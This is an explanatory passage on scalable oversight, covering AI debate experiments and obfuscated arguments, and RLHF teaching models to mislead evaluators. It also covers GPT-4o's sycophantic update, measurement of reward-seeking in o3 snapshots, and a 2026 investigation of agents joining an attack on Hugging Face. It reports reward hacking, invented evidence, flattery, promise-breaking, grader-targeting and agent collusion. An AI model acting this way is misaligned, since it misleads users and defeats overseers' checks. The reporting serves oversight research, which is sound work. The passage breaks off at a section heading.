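Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from random selections of pixels. It saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed, while they saw the whole image. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels from the pen stroke and could not misreport them. Both debaters were search programs that simulated thousands of ways the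 debate could continue before each move.

| | Accuracy with 4 pixels | Accuracy with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate in which the liar can change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate in which the liar commits to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits when it worked alone and between only two when the liar had to commit to a claim. When the liar could change its claim, the judge still chose among all ten, so its 74.4% accuracy is the fairer figure to compare with 59.4%. The gain is still substantial, given that a liar picked half of the pixels.

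Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. For example, the judge often accepted a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because the honest debater could reveal only inked pixels, so it couldn't show the blank space where an 8 would have had ink.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, B can find the false half by counting. The method fails if B knows the argument is wrong but cannot tell where. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update*, where people debated physics questions before human judges. They changed the rules several times to stop other tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later. But dishonest debaters could still often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

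Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example involving RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which unless it can factor the number.

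If the opponent can only guess which half contains the error, it will pick the correct half ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Random checks are not much better, since checking 20 random steps of a 1,000-step argument with one fatal flaw finds the flaw 2% of the time.

A judge who sided with whoever doubts a long argument would reject honest arguments too, because a dishonest debater can always claim that a correct argument contains an error somewhere. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument in which every step checked so far looks right. Barnes and Christiano thought that the honest debater might win the RSA case by explaining why factors are hard to find. They saw no similar solution for the physics questions.

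They concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for errors, or if many of its steps would have to be false for its conclusion to be wrong. For example, if a wrong conclusion required at least 200 of 1,000 steps to be false, checking 20 steps at random would reveal an error about 99% of the time when the conclusion was wrong. They thought many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

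These experiments used structured debates. In free-form debate, a dishonest debater can also change the subject or deliberately misread its opponent. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of debate.

### Two proposed repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Its protocols let the honest debater win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the problem is, so a person could help train a system that writes contracts by checking a few sentences of each contract. Some of the results allow for judges whose answers vary at random.

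This avoids obfuscation because the debater has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. In the software example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible. An argument short enough for an AI to follow can become far too long to write out once every step has to make sense to a person.

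Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, still narrows the debate to smaller claims but changes who has to find the error. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

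In the RSA argument, the estimator could give each half a 50% chance of being true. To defend its argument, the prover would have to show that one of these estimates is too low, which it can't do without knowing more about the factors than the estimator does.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. First, an honest prover can always win if it can break the problem into parts it can solve and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change whether the main claim is true. Second, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated or unstable, using computation comparable to the prover's.

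This safety also means that the protocol rejects some correct arguments. In a chain of 20 sub-judgements like the one discussed earlier, an estimator could defeat a sound argument by being slightly too pessimistic about each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable where people's judgements are imprecise anyway. But a long mathematical proof is often a chain of this kind, and the prover would need to find a more robust argument for the same result.

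The first preprint defined stability in a way that made the theorem's main proof wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became coauthors, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores an alternative in which a single system proves its answer to the judge without an opponent. It is still unclear whether obfuscation is common in practice. Irving has said that experiments since the original proposal were too weak to detect it.

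### Whether training finds the honest strategy

These guarantees describe the debaters' best available strategies, which training still has to find. Pfau writes in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that a developer relying on debate would have to show separately that the game rewards honesty once neither debater can improve, and that training has reached this point. A model could prevent this through what researchers call exploration hacking, which means avoiding behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as further requirements.

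*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the debaters know how the judge decides. In the paper's model, the debaters have to work this out from the judge's verdicts, one question at a time, and never see the true answers. Lechner and colleagues also think future AI's main advantage over people is more likely to be knowledge of facts about the world that people haven't learned than greater computing power.

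Competition can provably prevent debaters from learning. For some problems, two opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

They also prove that a few bad verdicts can lead to many more mistakes by the learner. For any number d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right. On those same problems, if the judge errs k times, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes, plus terms that matter less as k grows. With d = 10 and 50 bad verdicts, a learner relying on the judge could make hundreds of mistakes, compared with closer to 50 in ordinary learning. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real tasks resemble them, but they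 give reason to doubt that a judge who is right most of the time will be good enough.

### Why hidden evidence flatters debate

Most early experiments with language compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this baseline in a study with human debaters. The judge had to answer a question about a story that only the debaters had read. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges did better with debate, and many of their errors under consultancy happened because the consultant hid the relevant passage.

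*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) repeated the design with language models as debaters. The debaters could show the judge short quotations that a program had checked against the story. Both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or without any expert, and human judges did better than AI judges. Training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

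This design favours debate in two ways. First, the judge cannot see the story, so any genuine quotation helps. Two opponents looking for quotations give the judge evidence, which it needs more than help with reasoning. Second, the quotations are guaranteed to be real, like the pixels in the digit experiment. By contrast, an overseer reviewing AI-written code can usually see all the code but does not know whether it works. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage.

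Consultancy is also too weak a baseline for debate. If the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time, a judge who always accepts its answer will be right half the time. Real AI models usually give their best answer, so their advice is more reliable than chance.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate still beat consultancy. But where the judge could see all the evidence, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

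*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes another project, in which people who could not program judged debates about what a piece of code would output. The researchers stopped after two pilots, mainly because the models argued so poorly for wrong answers on easy questions that a win for the honest debater proved little.

### When a critic helps a judge

Elasky and colleagues avoided both sources of inflated results by showing the judge the whole problem and the proposed solution, and by having the consultant defend a solution it had produced itself. In their version of debate, a proposer writes and defends a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge labels it right or wrong. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with solutions that a program could check.

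The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also recorded how often judges who reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves rather than summarising what the participants wrote.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
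|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (may be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (may be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The first gain in the table depends partly on the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified them.

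In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, so the judge had little to gain from listening to it. With a critic present, the gpt-oss judge also mostly treated the critic's opinion as evidence to summarise and stopped checking the solution.

All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them. Recursive reward modelling relies on the assumption that evaluating is easier than doing, which therefore held in every pairing but didn't predict where debate would help. The three pairings with a good critic were also the three with a careful judge, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

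Judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Nearly all of this improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. On the code problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same improvement, which suggests that the benefit came from independent criticism and not just from more computation.

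In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. One reader commented that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", since the critic has no reason to mislead anyone. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. Their results are better evidence for asking an independent critic than for the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

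### Training with a critic that wants to win

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the zero-sum game in training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge in place of people. One copy of a Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and another copy argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

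Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting fake remarks from the judge or another participant, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. When a critic took part, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the solver didn't develop these tricks.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
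|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small, though it closes 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because length impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues limited objections to between 50 and 150 words, which stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. They expect that debate training will normally teach debaters to manipulate the judge unless something restrains them. They discuss another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious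 objections.

Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction, and those critics ended up quibbling like the others. When the judge was deliberately weakened, critics invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, where nobody was trying to exploit the judge.

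In another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. A model can apparently recognise that a solution is wrong without being able to persuade a weak judge of it, which counts against the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

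### People as judges

Human judges bring their existing beliefs to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured this with 507 participants across five experiments. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

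Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when people read a debate. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Debate helped, but it left accuracy only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the rise may reflect the low starting point, since the accuracy of people who are guessing tends to drift back towards 50%.

Pooling the judgements of several people, with more weight for the more confident, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further. Among people who judged alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right after the debate. That figure rose to 75% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

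AI judges gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues did not tell the judges what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (possibly by chance), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges already knew many of the answers, so a debater assigned to the false statement had more correct answers to talk them out of. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, could agree with a correct answer.

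In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10%. On the COVID-19 claims, people with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2% in accuracy, while sceptics who had started out wrong gained only 4.7%.

### An objection beside the score

These experiments suggest a possible improvement to runtime risk scores, though none tested it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy. A person reading an agent's own explanation of why its next action is safe is in that position too. A risk score of 0.8 warns this person but gives them nothing to check.

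The system could show one specific objection next to the risk score, such as "This command deletes the March backups, which the user asked to keep in the second message." The person could check that message and decide within seconds. A full debate might not be necessary, since most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments came from the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues' experience is a reason to keep the objection short.

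The conditions for a useful critic would presumably apply here too. The system that writes the objection would have to recognise dangerous actions better than the person reading it, and that person would have to check the message rather than simply trust the objection. A developer could test the second condition by planting false objections and counting how many people accept them.

The critic would also need to be allowed to raise no objection. At the hypothetical company, 99,990 of the 100,000 daily actions are harmless, and a critic rewarded only for persuading people to block actions would look for faults in all of them.

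## Models trained on the approval of people who cannot check the work

Critiques and debate are meant to help a judge evaluate work more accurately before training relies on the judge's verdicts. In ordinary RLHF, people often judge alone and in a hurry, and training rewards whatever they accept, including errors they didn't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model better at its task or only more convincing.

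### The same questions before and after training

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. One used questions from QuALITY, the reading test from Bowman's experiment, each with two possible answers. The model picked an answer and argued for it, and evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other used APPS, a collection of programming problems with about 34 tests each. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

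For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For the programming task, they hired 10 engineering and computer science students who knew the programming language. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. Each evaluator saw a given question only once and did not know whether the answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Both versions answered the same 250 questions per task.

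The researchers tried three training rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on earlier human judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

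| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it shows how much more convincing the wrong answers became. This is the miss rate of a check meant to stop wrong answers. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

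The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% but usually failed the evaluator's first test. In the reading task, both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more believable and its arguments contained fewer contradictions.

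As a control, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the reinforcement learning was the same in both cases.

### Why hidden errors earn a reward

Suppose an evaluator approves every correct answer and every wrong answer whose error goes unnoticed. If p is the share of answers that are correct and u is the share of wrong answers whose errors go unnoticed, then

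approval = p + (1 − p)u

Suppose a model answers correctly 50% of the time, and the evaluator approves every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones. The evaluator then approves 70% of all answers. Training could raise approval to 82.5% by increasing the model's accuracy to about 71%. It could also leave accuracy at 50% and increase the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves to 65%. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier to reach.

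If the evaluator approves a share u of wrong answers, an extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by only 1 − u points, because the evaluator would have approved some of those answers even if they had been wrong. The gain shrinks as errors become harder to see, from 0.6 points when u is 40% to 0.35 points when u is 65%.

A model can learn to mislead evaluators without intending to deceive them. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so if invented statistics score well, the model will produce more of them, whether or not it represents them as false. Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", meaning unintended by the developers. Their experiment didn't measure whether the models aimed to mislead people.

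### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models never saw the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. It could therefore learn to make its arguments sound right but could hardly learn to answer correctly. Its accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, roughly chance.

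Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, this time supplying the whole story, using a newer language model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human evaluators.

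Wen and colleagues said the missing information was part of the design, since human evaluators also work with limited information. But the paper did not mention it, and a developer would normally try to show a model the text it has to answer questions about. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, and better evidence about an extreme case in which the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't distinguish it from a wrong one. The human results are still valid for that case, because real people did approve more of the wrong answers.

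The programming task had fewer of these problems. Its length limits cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and may have encouraged dense code, but its reward had a realistic blind spot because it imitated the few simple tests that people write. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

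### The flattering version of GPT-4o

One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model overly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

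The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

The checks before release had the same weakness. The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

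Unlike the evaluators in Wen's experiment, these users could often see the behaviour. But a person rating one pleasant reply can't easily judge how months of such replies would affect them. The user trial collected the same kind of approval that the training rewarded, so it was not an independent check.

### Whether models learn to aim at the grader

A model might go further and learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

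The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put the grader in conflict with somebody else. They picked a trivial matter of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and made two copies of a model. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double. The other copy's documents had these preferences reversed. The measure is

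gap = (use of single marks when only the grader prefers them) − (use of single marks when only users prefer them)

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues did not put the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

To validate the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then checked whether the gaps revealed whom each model was trained to please. The gaps mostly did, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

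The main experiment used snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although using it would let the model complete its task. The researchers used documents about honesty this time and recorded how often the model broke its promise.

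| What the documents said | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents. The 9% figure is more informative, because it means that the model mostly kept its word once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested the model only under that condition would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

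These snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the graders were automated programs, not people. Højmark and colleagues considered other possible causes, such as later snapshots learning the documents better, and found none that explained the trend. Their method can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to avoid modification.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a grader. A reward-seeking agent might therefore behave well only where it expects the monitor to notice, though the experiments did not test this. Its stated reasoning might not reveal this. They cite a finding by Anthropic that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs that it was aware of a grader its written reasoning never mentioned.

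### Whether AI help repairs the evaluator

AI-written critiques can help people find errors, but a person who expects the model to be right may use any help to confirm its answer. Recchia and colleagues designed their two experiments around this problem. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, chatted with an AI model and answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat.

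| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
| People after the chat, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People after the chat, with the two arguments | 73% |
| Model asked directly | 75% |

The chat helped, but participants would have done slightly better by copying the model's direct answer every time. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly when asked directly, and 72 of them got it right. In 20 of these cases, the model had given the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. These 40 cases are real oversight, but it would be harder with a model that made the same mistake consistently.

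The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer.

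The help was part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Recchia and colleagues also blame confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Even participants who earned $15 for each correct answer grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. They may have taken support for any one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion.

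Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. But their scores varied much more, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers. Seeing the answer may have moved both good and bad researchers' scores closer to the model's accuracy. This group was small and not part of the randomised comparison, so its results can't confirm this. Misleading websites could also have raised people's confidence in wrong answers without any bias on their part.

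Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators may be biased even if nobody shows them the model's answer. Someone judging whether a highly capable model is telling the truth about its own goals probably already expects it to be right about most things. Other researchers have proposed countering confirmation bias by delaying when people see the AI's answer. For an agent's actions, this could mean that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's explanation or the risk score.

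### A proof that nobody has to read

In mathematics, a program can sometimes replace the human evaluator. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, so one person reading a line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to finish it. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

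To trust a proof like this, people only have to check two small things. One is the statement of the theorem. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ, and in ordinary notation it is

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

Mathematicians can read a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and the definitions it depends on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people added one to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. When people settle on the statement in advance, an AI can't make its task easier by proving a slightly different one that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis.

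The other is Lean's kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the kernel rejects any invalid step, however persuasive it looks. A longer proof only takes the kernel more time to check, whereas length makes obfuscated arguments very hard for a human to judge. People can also write separate versions of the checker and compare results, and can list the axioms a proof assumes.

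Few kinds of work can be checked this way. Even in mathematics, people first have to translate the necessary definitions and earlier results into Lean, though later projects can reuse that work. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where participants spent eight hours a day for five days on the remaining parts of a formal proof of the prime number theorem. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discusses the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Its author suspects that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, and that this is why few of the field's theorems have formal proofs.

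AI can make long proofs easier to write, but the statement being proved still has to capture what people want. A programmer might ask for a proof that a function always returns a sorted list, but forget to require that the list keep its original items. A function that always returns an empty list would satisfy this request. The kernel would accept the proof because the error is in the statement, which people have to read themselves.

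For much of what agents do, nobody knows how to write the statement. For example, "This email will not damage the customer's trust" has no formal definition, and its truth depends on a person's reaction. Developers can still check parts of such work mechanically, such as whether the email goes only to approved addresses, and leave the rest to human or AI judgement.

### How a risk score inherits a blind spot

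Wen and colleagues write that the reward used in training inherits the weaknesses of the human ratings behind it. A risk scorer that learns from human judgements has the same problem. If reviewers label a harmful kind of action as harmless, the scorer will learn to give it a low score.

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 past actions, of which 100 were harmful. They recognise 60 of these and mark the other 40 as harmless. Those 40 all involve sending customer records to an outside service in small batches. The developer then compares two scorers, one that has learned the labels perfectly and one that flags exactly the 100 harmful actions.

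| | Scorer that matches the labels | Scorer that catches all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Actions flagged | 60 | 100 |
| Precision according to the labels | 100% | 60% |
| Miss rate according to the labels | 0% | 0% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |
| True miss rate | 40% | 0% |

The labels make the better scorer look worse, because the 40 extra cases it catches count as false alarms. A developer who relied on the labels would choose the scorer that misses 40% of the harm. More labels from the same reviewers wouldn't help, since they would contain the same mistake.

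Random mistakes do less damage. If the reviewers had missed 40% of every kind of harm, most examples of each kind would still carry the right label. A scorer could then learn that every kind is dangerous and outperform the reviewers, which is the hope behind weak-to-strong generalisation.

Labels based on later outcomes, such as a confirmed data leak, can correct a shared blind spot, but only for harms that someone eventually discovers. Developers can also plant harmful examples, whose true labels they know. Wen and colleagues found a limit to this approach when they tested a detector that reads a model's activations. Other researchers had trained a model to write flawed code in response to a trigger, and a similar detector scored its flawed programs higher than its sound ones 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues tested their detector on incorrect programs that RLHF had made more convincing,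 and it did little better than chance.

The deliberately trained model may have had a recognisable internal state when it saw the trigger, while the RLHF model may have had no internal sign that its program was wrong. If so, even a near-perfect score on planted sabotage is weak evidence that a detector will catch errors a model learned by accident.

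## METR's 2026 investigation at OpenAI: more records than people could read

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on an internal cybersecurity test started using an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how heavily they had to rely on AI to find it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

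Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, to make sense of about 1,300 transcripts, while Wen's evaluators had ten minutes to judge a short program. Each transcript records what one agent reasoned, did and saw during its run, and many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the transcripts contained as much text as 10,000 novels. Each researcher would have had to read the equivalent of about 550 novels a day to get through them all in six days.

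OpenAI also supplied about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to post, so the entries made up just over 70,000 messages and files.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They estimate they used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised their rate limit for the model tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

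### How people and analysis agents divided the work

The researchers called their AI readers analysis agents. Much of the work on the transcripts followed four steps:

1. People chose 12 topics to search for, such as attempts to deceive humans or tamper with transcripts.
2. For each topic, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections. It listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
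3. An analysis agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, followed some of them up in the transcripts, and wrote a report.
4. People read the reports and looked up some of the passages.

The ratings in the second step worked much like a risk score, although they came after the event. They largely determined which entries anybody would look at again.

People also read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts. Analysis agents had picked out most of these parts, OpenAI's researchers suggested some, and others were chosen at random. Some facts were easy to spot-check. For example, the transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

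Checking an interpretation was much harder, because messages and reasoning often made little sense without the surrounding text. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Albergotti. For three of the 12 searches, the researchers had little time to read the final analysis.

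### What the analysis agents got wrong

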